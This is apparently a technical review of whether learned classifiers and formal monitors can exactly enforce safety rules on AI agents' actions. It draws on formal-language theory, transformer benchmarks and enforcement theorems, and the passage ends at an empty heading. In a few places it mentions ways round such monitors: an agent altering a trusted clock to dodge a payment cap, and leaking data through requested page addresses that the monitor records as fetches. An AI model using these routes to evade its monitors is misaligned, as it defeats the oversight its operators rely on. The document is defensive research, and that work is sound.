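A task counted as easy if at least one trained network or language model scored 90% or more at the largest size (and, for length generalisation, at every size up to it). For most tasks, accuracy was rescaled so that always giving the most common answer would score zero.

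Four of the seven theories are star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. Two others model communication and set no limit on the computation at each position. MPC (massively parallel computation) treats a transformer as many computers exchanging messages in rounds, and BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) limits how much information can pass from the beginning of an input to the rest. The seventh, sensitivity, is the only theory about learning, and it applies to just nine of the tasks. The table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory, and its last row gives the score for calling every task hard.

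| Theory | In-distribution learning | Length generalisation | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

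The TC0 theory does worse than the last row in every column. It classifies 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, but training often failed to find solutions that this upper bound allows. Of the theories that cover all the tasks, only C-RASP clearly beats the last row on length generalisation. None of the seven theories clearly beats it on pretrained models.

Across all the theories, "hard" predictions were right in 34 of 40 cases for in-distribution learning, 27 of 34 for length generalisation and 38 of 40 for pretrained models. "Easy" predictions were right in 47 of 83, 33 of 68 and 11 of 69 cases respectively. Part of this difference arises because most of the tasks turned out to be hard, so a "hard" prediction was more likely to be right by chance. But even for in-distribution learning, where 58% of the tasks were hard, "hard" predictions were right 85% of the time.

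Theories of what transformers can express correctly predict that they struggle with parity, but don't always explain why. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all make parity hard because their idealised transformers can't express it at every length. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers failed at parity with inputs of only eight bits. The networks trained on 65,536 examples, although there are only 256 possible inputs, and got 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples right. A theorem about unlimited lengths can't explain this failure, because a table of 256 answers would have been enough and a network of this size has about three million weights. The barrier was optimisation, since training failed to find weights that solved the task.

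Another task, checking whether a given edge appears in a list of a graph's edges, shows how much the training examples matter. Transformers failed to learn it when given only the final answer for each example. After Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not, transformers learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. One configuration generalised from size 32 to size 256.

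Length generalisation also depended heavily on the position encoding, and no single encoding worked for every task. With one kind of bracket, which is the approval rule's type of problem, one of 135 training runs generalised to 256 pairs. That run used no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the string. No run generalised to that length with two kinds of bracket and no limit on depth, as in the nesting rule.

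The five language models solved only two of the tasks at length 128: checking whether every bit is 1 and finding an edge in a list. They failed at majority, which small transformers had learned and generalised. These models are older than the strongest now available. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most task settings up to length 128; the exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition and one of the retrieval tasks.

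### Tracking state over long traces

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests the four grades of finite-state rule on a benchmark called StateBench. Each problem gives the starting values of up to 16 variables and then a list of updates, and the task is to find the final values. The general version contains swaps, like the custody rule. The soluble version replaces each swap with an addition to a variable's own value. The aperiodic version writes the new value directly, and the r-trivial version only writes a variable's starting value again. All four versions of a problem have the same variables and the same number of updates in the same places.

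The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at the training lengths. Without position encodings, they got worse as soon as the problems were longer. With rotary encodings, a common type, they got worse only beyond about ten times the training length. Transformers also didn't generalise on soluble problems, and they failed to fully learn the general problems even at the training lengths.

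Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly from 256 to 64,000 updates on the first three grades. On general problems it was perfect at the training lengths but not far beyond. The version that allows negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them got worse as soon as problems exceeded the training length. Models that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention performed much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

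Transformers fell short of what the theorems allow on r-trivial problems, as did Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues on general ones. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did better on soluble problems than earlier theory had suggested, but it's not clear that the trained networks use the rounding trick from the previous section.

The researchers also tested open models that had not been trained on these problems, with five answer choices per problem. They wrote each problem in six formats, such as code, spreadsheet instructions and a story about people moving between rooms, and reported each model's results in its best format. Even in that format, two models with seven billion parameters reached only about 90% on aperiodic problems and were at chance on general problems of every length. Format mattered a great deal for small models, some of which were nearly perfect on r-trivial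 problems in one format and near chance on the same problems in another.

Finally, they tested four frontier models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but fell to chance on soluble and general problems once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest problems have about 15 tokens per update in the wordiest format, so this range is roughly 700 to 4,300 updates. An agent that works for days could plausibly produce a trace that long.

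### Sensitive rules

The frontier models succeed at the aperiodic grade and fail from the soluble grade up. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation for why transformers have trouble with these higher grades, based on the number of places in an input where a single change would change the answer.

For a yes-or-no function $f$ of $n$ bits, let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The *average sensitivity* of $f$ is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs:

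$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \bigl|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\bigr|.$$

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the parity of $n$ bits has an average sensitivity of $n$. The average sensitivity of majority grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, and is about 8 for 101 bits, because a single bit matters only when the count is close. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every length. The toggle rule is as sensitive as parity, since adding or removing a press anywhere in a trace changes whether the system ends up armed.

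A transformer finds this difficult because changing one of $n$ inputs typically moves an attention average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to turn that tiny difference into a complete reversal of its output. It can do so with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales a vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the division magnifies the differences between them. Hahn and Rofin prove that

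$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\bigr] \;\geq\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where Blowup measures this magnification, $C$ depends mainly on the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows nearly as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. For majority it stays bounded.

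The magnification also applies to small errors in the weights. If the weights of a wide transformer that computes parity, with outputs of 1 and −1, move slightly in a random direction, the average squared change in its output is at least about 1 on long enough inputs, however small the move. A network that always answers 0 has an average squared error of 1. Correct settings for parity are therefore isolated points, surrounded by settings that do badly on long inputs. Training has trouble finding such a point, and getting close to it isn't enough for length generalisation.

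Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The steepness of the error around the solution rose steadily with length for parity, and was orders of magnitude lower for majority and two other functions. At 25 bits, the steepness rose sharply when the error fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, but the remaining runs show that transformers can sometimes learn parity at short lengths. The failure at eight bits that Altabaa and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the training method.

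In another experiment, the researchers generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across the remaining inputs, the functions the transformers learned were less sensitive to changes in single bits than the real ones. If this carries over to monitors, a transformer trained on too few examples of a toggle-like rule would tend to learn a smoother rule, in which single events matter less than they should.

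StateBench supports the connection between sensitivity and difficulty. It measures sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final answer. The median was 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic problems, 0.76 for soluble problems and 0.75 for general problems. Among general problems, the more sensitive ones were harder even for models that had learned the task. Training on problems in order of increasing sensitivity hardly helped.

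The theorem has limits that matter for monitors. It describes what happens as inputs become very long, but doesn't give a length at which training should start to fail. It describes the loss landscape, not how training searches it. Hahn and Rofin proved it for transformers without the causal mask that language models use, and left open whether it holds for masked ones. It also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, whereas a real trace might contain three presses among thousands of other events.

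Sensitivity can't explain every failure either. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers could not learn to retrieve two or three bits from given positions and compute their parity, although this function has low sensitivity. In StateBench, transformers failed to generalise on aperiodic problems, which are no more sensitive than r-trivial ones. The mode rule also has low sensitivity, since most changes to a trace don't affect its verdict.

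### Rules that counting can check

*C-RASP* is a small programming language that describes which rules a transformer can check by counting. At each position of a trace, a program can test which event occurred there, count how many positions so far have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the resulting yes-or-no values. The answer at the last position is the verdict. The approval rule has a short program:

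1. $A(i)$ is the number of approvals up to position $i$, and $R(i)$ is the number of releases.
2. $V(i)$ is true if $R(i) > A(i)$.
3. $B(i)$ is the number of positions up to $i$ at which $V$ is true.
4. The program accepts a trace of length $n$ if $B(n) = 0$.

The program for the revocation rule is just as simple. It marks every *send* where the count of revocations is above zero, and accepts if there are no marks.

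Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected such programs to training. They also let programs look back a fixed distance and check where a position falls in a repeating pattern, such as whether it is odd or even. In their idealised training, the learner is given the correct answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$. It then picks a transformer for inputs up to length $n$ that matches all those answers and comes close to minimising a penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on position alone.

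They proved that if a C-RASP program exists for the rule, then for all large enough $n$, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length $n$ after training only on inputs up to length $n/2$. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are long enough to reveal the mistake. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, so eventually only correct ones remain.

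Most of the example rules have no such program. Huang and colleagues proved this for parity, and hence for the toggle rule's basic problem. Custody includes the same problem, because repeated swaps of accounts 1 and 2 move the credential back and forth like a toggle. Huang and colleagues also proved it for the set of strings whose last non-neutral symbol is a particular letter, which is the core of the mode rule. The number of commands of each kind doesn't determine which came last, and adding more counts to the program doesn't solve the problem.

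The plan rule fails because it requires too much information. A transformer of the kind the theorem covers can pass only an amount of information proportional to $\log n$ from the first half of an input to the second, but a plan of $n/2$ items can require an amount proportional to $n$. If no item in the plan repeats, however, the network can find its place by looking for the earlier occurrence of the current item and reading the item after it. In experiments, transformers generalised when copying strings without repetition but had difficulty when items repeated.

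Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 finite-state languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four, including the language that resembles the mode rule. Earlier work had found that LSTMs did well on nearly all 17. Whether a language had a C-RASP program predicted the transformers' results much better than circuit classes or standard measures of finite-state complexity did.

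These programs offer no practical guarantee, though. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the result assumes an idealised learner and training inputs that keep getting longer, whereas real training uses a sample of the inputs and stops. Developers would also like to know how long the training traces must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one its authors know of, but reports that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general. A restricted version with finite precision has a bound, but it is exponential. The transformers that Huang and colleagues trained, however, generalised after training on only 50 symbols.

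Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions based on C-RASP can be wrong in both directions. C-RASP has programs for nested brackets of limited depth, but transformers that learned this task on short inputs didn't generalise well to longer ones. It has no program for finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it, yet transformers learned this task and generalised to 256 symbols in 5 of the 27 configurations. C-RASP counts every earlier position equally, whereas real attention can pick out positions by their content.

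The second error and the mode rule both involve finding the most recent event of some kind, but the error may not show that a network can learn the rule. The task used only four symbols, so the earlier occurrence is usually a few positions back, while the latest mode command may be hundreds of events back.

### What a rule's class predicts

For each example rule, the table gives the circuit class, whether a C-RASP program exists, and the result for the most similar task in these experiments. All results are for transformers trained from scratch.

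| Rule | Circuit class | C-RASP program | Most similar task | Did transformers generalise to longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | AC0 | Yes | Whether a symbol occurs | Yes, to 8 times the training length |
| Mode | AC0 | No | Which of two symbols came last | No |
| Plan | AC0 | No | Copying with repeated items | No |
| Approval | TC0 | Yes | One kind of bracket | Yes, in 1 of 135 runs |
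| Nesting | TC0 | No | Two kinds of bracket | No |
| Toggle | TC0 | No | Parity | No, and failed at the training lengths |
| Custody | NC1-complete | No | StateBench with swaps | No, and failed at the training lengths |

A rule's Chomsky class is of little use for predicting whether transformers generalise on it. Transformers generalised on only one of the tasks resembling the four finite-state rules, the one resembling the revocation rule. They did better on the task resembling the context-free approval rule than on the one resembling the mode rule. Circuit classes predict failure well when they exclude a rule, as with the custody rule, but they exclude few rules. Three of the seven rules are in AC0, yet transformers failed to generalise on the tasks resembling two of them.

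C-RASP's predictions match every row, but this overstates its reliability because researchers already knew some of these results when they developed the theory, and the seven tasks exclude cases where it is known to be wrong. The tests by Altabaa and colleagues are a fairer measure. For length generalisation, C-RASP was right about eight of the nine tasks it classed as hard and five of the seven it classed as easy. A developer who finds that a rule has no C-RASP program therefore has good reason to expect a transformer to fail on long traces. The existence of a program is weaker evidence that a transformer will succeed. The approval rule has a program, yet only 1 run in 135 succeeded.

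The Chomsky class is a much better guide to what recurrent networks learn. In experiments by Delétang and colleagues, simple recurrent networks learned all the regular tasks and no others. Gated DeltaNet handled three of the four grades of finite-state rule at 250 times its training length. On the fourth grade, which contains the custody rule, even the version with negative eigenvalues, trained on up to 256 updates, remained accurate only to about 2,500.

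## What a safety monitor is and when it is exact

Most of the networks in these experiments read a complete input and then gave an answer. A monitor meant to prevent harm can't wait for the complete trace, because by then the agent has already sent the message or moved the money. A *runtime monitor* is a machine that reads a trace event by event and must return a verdict before the next event takes effect. Firewalls work this way, as does the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an action after the agent proposes it and before it runs. Such a monitor has a record of what the agent has done and is about to do, but not of what it will do later. For some rules, this makes an exact monitor impossible, however much memory it has.

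### Safety and liveness

An agent may run indefinitely, so the theory of monitors covers infinite traces as well as finite ones. A finite trace is a *bad prefix* for a rule if every continuation of it breaks the rule. In the mid-1980s Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined a *safety property* as a rule for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. In symbols, let $P$ be the set of infinite traces that comply, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ events of $x$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

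$$\text{for every } x \notin P \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \text{ for every } y.$$

The revocation rule is a safety property because any trace that breaks it contains a first *send* after a *revoke*, and no later event can make that message legal.

A *liveness property* is a rule with no bad prefixes, so every finite trace has some continuation that complies. One example is "every payment is eventually confirmed". An agent that pays and then reads files forever breaks this rule, but not at any particular moment, because the next event could always be the confirmation. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. Under "every payment is confirmed within 50 events", the bad prefix ends at the 50th event after the payment if no confirmation has occurred.

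*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a finite trace definitive if every continuation of it has the same verdict. For "the agent eventually writes a report", a monitor can return a final "yes" as soon as the report exists, but never a final "no". The payment rule without a deadline has no definitive traces, because the agent might pay again after any confirmation.

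Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues have since given a different, computer-checked proof. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of a rule that one event must never happen and another must eventually happen. A monitor can detect the violations in which the forbidden event occurs, but no monitor can detect all violations, because in some the only failure is that the required event never happens.

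The seven example rules are all safety properties, but only because stopping early does not break them. The nesting rule would include a liveness requirement if it also required the agent to close every task it opened. The textbook languages of correctly nested brackets do have this requirement, because they exclude any string with an unclosed bracket. A monitor for the nesting rule therefore has to recognise all beginnings of correctly nested strings, not just complete ones.

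Some policies, such as Schneider's example of information flow, are not properties of individual traces. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Such a policy doesn't correspond to a set of compliant traces, so the first premise of the argument from class to error doesn't cover it.

### Soundness and transparency

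A monitor is *sound* if the actions that take effect always comply with the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never disturbs a compliant trace. An *exact* monitor is both sound and transparent for traces of every length. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker use the term "effective" for this combination in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

Either requirement is trivial to meet without the other. For the revocation rule, a monitor that blocks every action is sound, but it blocks messages the user has consented to. A monitor that allows every action is transparent, but it misses every violation.

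Less extreme monitors can have the same faults. A finite-state monitor for the approval rule might count unused approvals up to 1,000 and ignore any beyond that. It is sound because its count never exceeds the true number, so it never allows a release without an approval. But after 1,001 approvals followed by 1,000 releases, its count is zero, and it blocks the next release even though the rule permits it. No finite-state monitor is exact for this rule, but this one errs only by blocking permitted releases.

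A monitor that enforces a stricter rule is also sound for the original one. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule can have significant drawbacks, and gives the extreme case of a rule that no run satisfies.

### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider analysed monitors that watch a system's steps and end the run if the next step would break the policy. The analysis leaves out tools that examine a program's code in advance, because they can draw conclusions about steps that the program has not yet taken. Schneider showed that monitors in this class can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

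1. The monitor judges each run without reference to other possible runs. The policy must therefore be a property of individual runs, which excludes information flow.
2. The monitor can't tell whether the run will continue. If the run so far would be a violation were it to end now, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later event could have put things right. In an enforceable policy, therefore, every continuation of a violating run is also a violation.
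3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of events.

Every run that violates the policy must therefore have a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning after which every continuation violates the policy.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. A two-state machine enforces this policy, which is the same as the revocation rule except for the names of the events. In another example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has received a payment from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can comply by doing nothing.

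The converse is false, because no such monitor can enforce some safety properties. Suppose a policy forbids keeping a user waiting for a resource for more than ten seconds. The bad prefix is a wait that exceeds ten seconds, and a monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. If the policy counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

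The same problem can arise with agents. A monitor can't stop a user from revoking consent, so it can't enforce a rule that consent stays in place during a transfer. It can only prevent the transfer from starting. In each of the seven example rules, an action by the agent, such as sending, signing or releasing, completes the violation, so a monitor that controls the agent's actions can always prevent it.

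Schneider's machines may have infinitely many states, because some safety properties require a record that keeps growing. Schneider expected this to matter little in practice, since real policies seemed to need only modest storage. That expectation is still reasonable for ordinary programs. Even the plan rule needs only about 200 kilobytes for a plan of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. But a recurrent network with 16,000 bits of state has only 2 kilobytes.

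### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce properties beyond safety if they can do more than stop the run. Their *edit automata*, introduced in *Edit Automata* (2003), can suppress an action that a program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. Their first analysis assumed that every program eventually ends, and their 2005 paper removed that assumption.

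An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the agent attempts a payment, the automaton stores it instead of letting it through. It also stores all later actions, to keep them in order, and releases everything when the confirmation arrives. On the trace *pay, read, confirm*, nothing happens until the third event, and then all three take effect. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment never takes effect, so the actions that do take effect always comply. The automaton delays compliant traces but does not otherwise change them.

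This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A beginning satisfies the payment rule if it contains no unconfirmed payment. An infinite trace that satisfies the rule therefore keeps reaching points where every payment so far is confirmed, and the automaton can empty its store at each of them. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

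A monitor has this extra power only if it can delay actions. Database systems often allow this, because they can prepare a group of changes and carry them out together. But an agent usually needs the result of one tool call to decide on the next. If the monitor holds back a search or a booking, the agent may never reach the event that would have released the call.

### More memory, more rules

Among monitors that can't delay actions, memory determines which policies each can enforce. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that store only the set of events that have occurred, without their order or number. These "shallow-history" monitors can enforce the revocation rule and the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has opened one bank's files from opening a competing bank's.

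Fong proved that shallow-history monitors, which store only the set of past actions, are weaker than monitors with a full history. His proof uses a policy that permits only the traces *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. A shallow-history monitor stores the same set after *ab* as after *ba*. Since it must allow *c* after *ab*, it also allows *c* after *ba*, which the policy forbids. The mode rule fails for the same reason, because the set doesn't show which of the two commands came last. The toggle rule fails because one press and two presses give the same set.

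With a finite alphabet, the stored set can only grow, so the monitor never returns to a state it has left. Every rule that a shallow-history monitor can enforce is therefore r-trivial, the lowest of the four grades of finite-state rule. Some r-trivial rules, such as Fong's policy, cannot be enforced by a shallow-history monitor. If the monitor can erase events from its set, it can follow the mode rule by keeping only the latest command.

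Fong's classes of monitor form a lattice, in which two classes can each enforce policies that the other can't. Java, for instance, has used *stack inspection*, in which a program's permissions depend on which of its subprograms are currently running. Stack inspection can forbid an action while a certain subprogram is running, which a shallow-history monitor can't do, because its set doesn't show whether every call to that subprogram has ended. But a shallow-history monitor can forbid the action after the subprogram has finished, which stack inspection can't do, because by then the stack no longer contains the subprogram.

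The comparison also depends on what counts as an event. If every event comes with its position number, the set of events determines their order, and a shallow-history monitor becomes as powerful as any other. Position encodings function similarly in a transformer.

*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) examines monitors with more memory than a finite-state machine. A register monitor has a fixed number of control states and $k$ registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size. It can carry out only a bounded number of instructions per event. In the simplest version, the registers are counters that the monitor can increase by one, copy and compare with each other. Two counters are enough to check the approval rule, one for approvals and one for releases. The paper uses the same rule, with requests and grants, as its typical example of what finite-state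 monitors can't check.

$k+1$ counters are always more powerful than $k$, and the proof is a count of the same type as the Myhill–Nerode argument. For example, a procedure might have three stages (request, approval and release), with never more approvals than requests or more releases than approvals. The monitor has to track how many requests are waiting for approval and how many approvals are waiting for release. After up to 1,000 events, there are 251,001 possible pairs of these two numbers.

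A monitor with two counters can only compare their values, so only the difference between them matters. If each counter rises by at most one per event, that difference has 2,001 possible values after 1,000 events, so the monitor needs at least 126 control states to distinguish all the pairs. For a million events it needs about 125,000, so no fixed number is enough. With three counters, one for each stage, the monitor can follow the rule at any length. In general, the number of classes for a rule with $k+1$ stages grows at least as fast as $n^k$, while $k$ counters can distinguish only a number proportional to $n^{k-1}$.

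This sequence of increasingly powerful monitors ends if the monitor can also add registers together. Adding a register to itself doubles it, which appends a digit in binary, so one number can store an entire trace, much as Siegelmann and Sontag's network stored a tape. Ferrère and colleagues showed that six such registers are enough to monitor every safety property that a computer can check. The monitor stores new events in two registers while the other four simulate a Turing machine that processes the backlog.

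However, a monitor of this kind may report a violation long after it has happened. If it must report each violation immediately, two adding registers cannot do everything that three counters can. Under this requirement, even monitors that can multiply can't check that no key occurs twice in a sequence, which security protocols commonly need. Their memory could hold all the keys, but they run a fixed number of instructions per event, which is too few to compare a new key with all the earlier ones. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits it in a similar way.

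Researchers still use register monitors. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) adapts them to measure fairness. Its monitors can multiply and divide the values in their registers, and they output a range of numbers instead of a verdict.

Like the Chomsky classes, these classes of monitor form a strict hierarchy when each adds memory to the one before. The table lists the example rules that a monitor with each kind of memory can enforce exactly.

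| Memory | Language class | Example rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of the finite-state class | None |
| The set of past events | Part of the r-trivial grade | Revocation |
| A fixed number of states | Finite-state | Revocation, mode, toggle, custody |
| States and one counter that goes up and down | Part of the context-free class | Revocation, mode, toggle, custody, approval |
| States and a stack | Context-free, without guessing | Revocation, mode, toggle, custody, approval, nesting |
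| A tape as long as the trace | Context-sensitive | All seven |

A monitor with several counters has no single place in this order, for the same reason that the log-precision LSTM does not match any single level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

### Deciding before an irreversible action

Monitors for AI agents often have to decide whether to allow irreversible actions, such as sending an email or transferring money. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) determined exactly which policies a monitor can enforce in this situation.

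Ray calls the monitor a *gate*. Before each tool call, the gate receives the history of actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to basic yes-or-no questions called predicates. It then allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes another. An allowed action takes effect immediately and permanently. A blocked action never takes effect, so it does not enter the history. Each gate has a particular type of memory, such as a fixed number of states or a set of counters.

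A *good prefix* is a finite trace that does not contain a bad prefix, so it still has some compliant continuation. Ray's first theorem covers any policy with which at least one trace complies. A gate can enforce the policy exactly if and only if

1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. a machine with the gate's type of memory, and access to the same predicates, recognises the set of good prefixes.

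The theorem has to exclude the policy that no trace satisfies, because even a monitor that blocked everything would violate that policy. Ligatti and colleagues had found that this is the only computable safety property that no monitor can enforce.

#### From a recogniser to a gate

One half of the proof builds a gate from a machine that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs this machine on the actions that have taken effect. When the agent proposes an action, the gate computes which state the machine would enter. If that state means the trace would no longer be a good prefix, the gate blocks the action and leaves the machine in its current state. Otherwise it allows the action and moves the machine to the new state.

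This gate is sound because the actions that take effect always form a good prefix, and every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix. It is also transparent because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never blocks any of it.

The machine's state should not change when the gate blocks an action. Suppose an agent proposes a release when there are no unused approvals, and the gate blocks it but still subtracts one from the count. After the next approval, the count is zero instead of one, so the gate blocks a legal release.

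#### From a gate to a recogniser

The other half starts with an exact gate and shows that both conditions must hold. Suppose first that the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace violates it, even though every finite beginning of that trace can be extended to a compliant one. For the payment rule, one such trace is *pay* followed by *read* forever.

When the agent proposes this trace, transparency requires the gate to allow the first event, *pay*, because a compliant trace can start with *pay, confirm* and continue with only reads, and the gate has no information about future events. The gate must also allow the second event, *read*, because another compliant trace starts with *pay, read, confirm*. The same argument applies at every later step, so the gate allows the entire violating trace and is not sound.

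Suppose the policy is a safety property and the gate is exact. We can then build a recogniser that gives the gate the events of a finite trace as proposals and rejects the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow an event. If the trace is a good prefix, it has a compliant continuation, so by transparency the gate allows every event. Otherwise, some event is the first to make the trace bad. The gate allows every event before that one, by transparency, but does not allow that event, by soundness. The recogniser therefore accepts exactly the good prefixes. It needs only the gate's memory and one extra state for "rejected".

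A gate that decides partly at random can still enforce only safety properties if it must be sound and transparent with probability one. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't help with the payment rule either. If it replaces the payment with something else, it changes a compliant trace, and if it substitutes an equivalent payment, that payment may also remain unconfirmed. The gate is therefore strictly weaker than an edit automaton, which can delay actions.

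The second condition follows almost directly from the definitions, because a gate that never makes a mistake is a recogniser. Ray presents the result as a refinement of earlier work on enforcement, for actions that carry data and can't be reversed. The result identifies which language the monitor has to recognise, which makes the fourth premise of the argument from class to error precise.

In Ray's model, an exact gate must also keep allowing legal actions after it blocks a violation. A blocked action never enters the history, so the gate makes its next decision as if the agent had never proposed it. If the next proposal is legal, the history followed by that proposal is the start of some compliant trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow it.

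### Payment caps and revocation

Real actions carry data, such as a recipient and an amount. Ray's gates therefore have three kinds of memory: a fixed number of control states, a fixed number of registers that each store an item of data, and a separate counter for each *key*, which is a label such as a recipient's name. Each counter starts at zero. A register is enough to enforce a rule that only the logged-in user may open a file, because the gate can store that user's name and compare it with the name on each request.

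One of Ray's main examples is a payment cap, which limits the total transferred to any recipient in one day to a fixed sum. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day. When the agent proposes a transfer, the gate adds the amount to that counter's current value and compares the result with the cap.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 dollars. The agent transfers 600 dollars to Ana, and the gate sets Ana's counter to 600. The agent then proposes another 500 for Ana. The gate blocks this transfer, because the total would be 1,100, and leaves the counter at 600. A transfer of 300 to Ana is still legal and brings the counter to 900. A transfer of 500 to Ben is also legal, because Ben has a separate counter. Each day has new keys, whose counters start at zero, so the gate never has to reset anything. The gate does need a trusted clock, because an agent that could alter the date could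 avoid the cap.

The cap is a safety property because later events can't undo a transfer that exceeds it. The good prefixes are the traces in which no total has ever exceeded the cap. The keyed counters recognise exactly these traces, so the gate is exact by Ray's theorem.

The revocation rule, another of Ray's examples, needs only two control states, one for before the revocation and one for after it. It uses no counters or registers.

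In the terms of the Chomsky hierarchy, the payment cap is finite-state if there is a fixed list of recipients. With 20 recipients and amounts in whole dollars, each total has 1,001 possible values, so a finite-state machine needs about $10^{60}$ states to track one day. A program with 20 counters stores the same information in about 200 bits. If the agent can pay anyone, there is no limit to the number of recipients or to the memory that the gate may need. The alphabet is then infinite as well, which the usual definition of the hierarchy does not allow. Each counter still needs only about 10 bits, because the gate never lets it exceed the cap, and Ray shows that the time to check a transfer grows only as the logarithm of the number of keys stored. (Whether a written policy can ever be violated is a separate question, and for some kinds of counter Ray proves it undecidable.)

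### Exactness and language class

The second half of Ray's argument works for any deterministic gate whose memory can also record a rejection, including one with a stack or a tape instead of registers or counters. Ray's matching condition for arbitrary computable gates is that the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide, using the same predicates, whether a finite trace is a good prefix.

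By the same reasoning, whether a neural network can be an exact monitor depends on the class of languages it can recognize. A fixed-precision recurrent network that acts as a gate can be exact only for safety properties whose good prefixes form a finite-state language with no more equivalence classes than the network has states. For a log-precision transformer that reads the whole history before each decision, the good prefixes must form a language in TC0, which is a circuit class and not a level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

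All of this assumes that the predicates are correct. For the payment cap, this is fairly easy to ensure, because the recipient and the amount are explicit in the tool call. Another of Ray's policies is that the agent must never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is simple, but deciding whether a text contains personal information requires a fallible judge, and the theorem does not cover the judge's mistakes.

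Schneider pointed out that a machine that forbids *send* after a file has been read is correct only if *send* includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be hard to find. For example, an agent with web access could pass on information by putting it in the address of a page it requests. If the monitor's input records this as *fetch*, the machine for the revocation rule will make no error on the symbols it receives, but the information will still get out.

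## Whether containment shows that a learned monitor must err

By Ray's theorem, a gate whose memory can't recognise a rule's good prefixes makes at least one mistake in applying the rule. Applying the theorem to a learned monitor, such as a classifier that screens an agent's actions, requires showing that the rule defines a language, that the monitor as a whole can't recognise that language, and that traces can become long enough for a mistake to occur. Even then, the monitor may err very rarely, or only by blocking actions that the rule allows.

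### Rules without a definition

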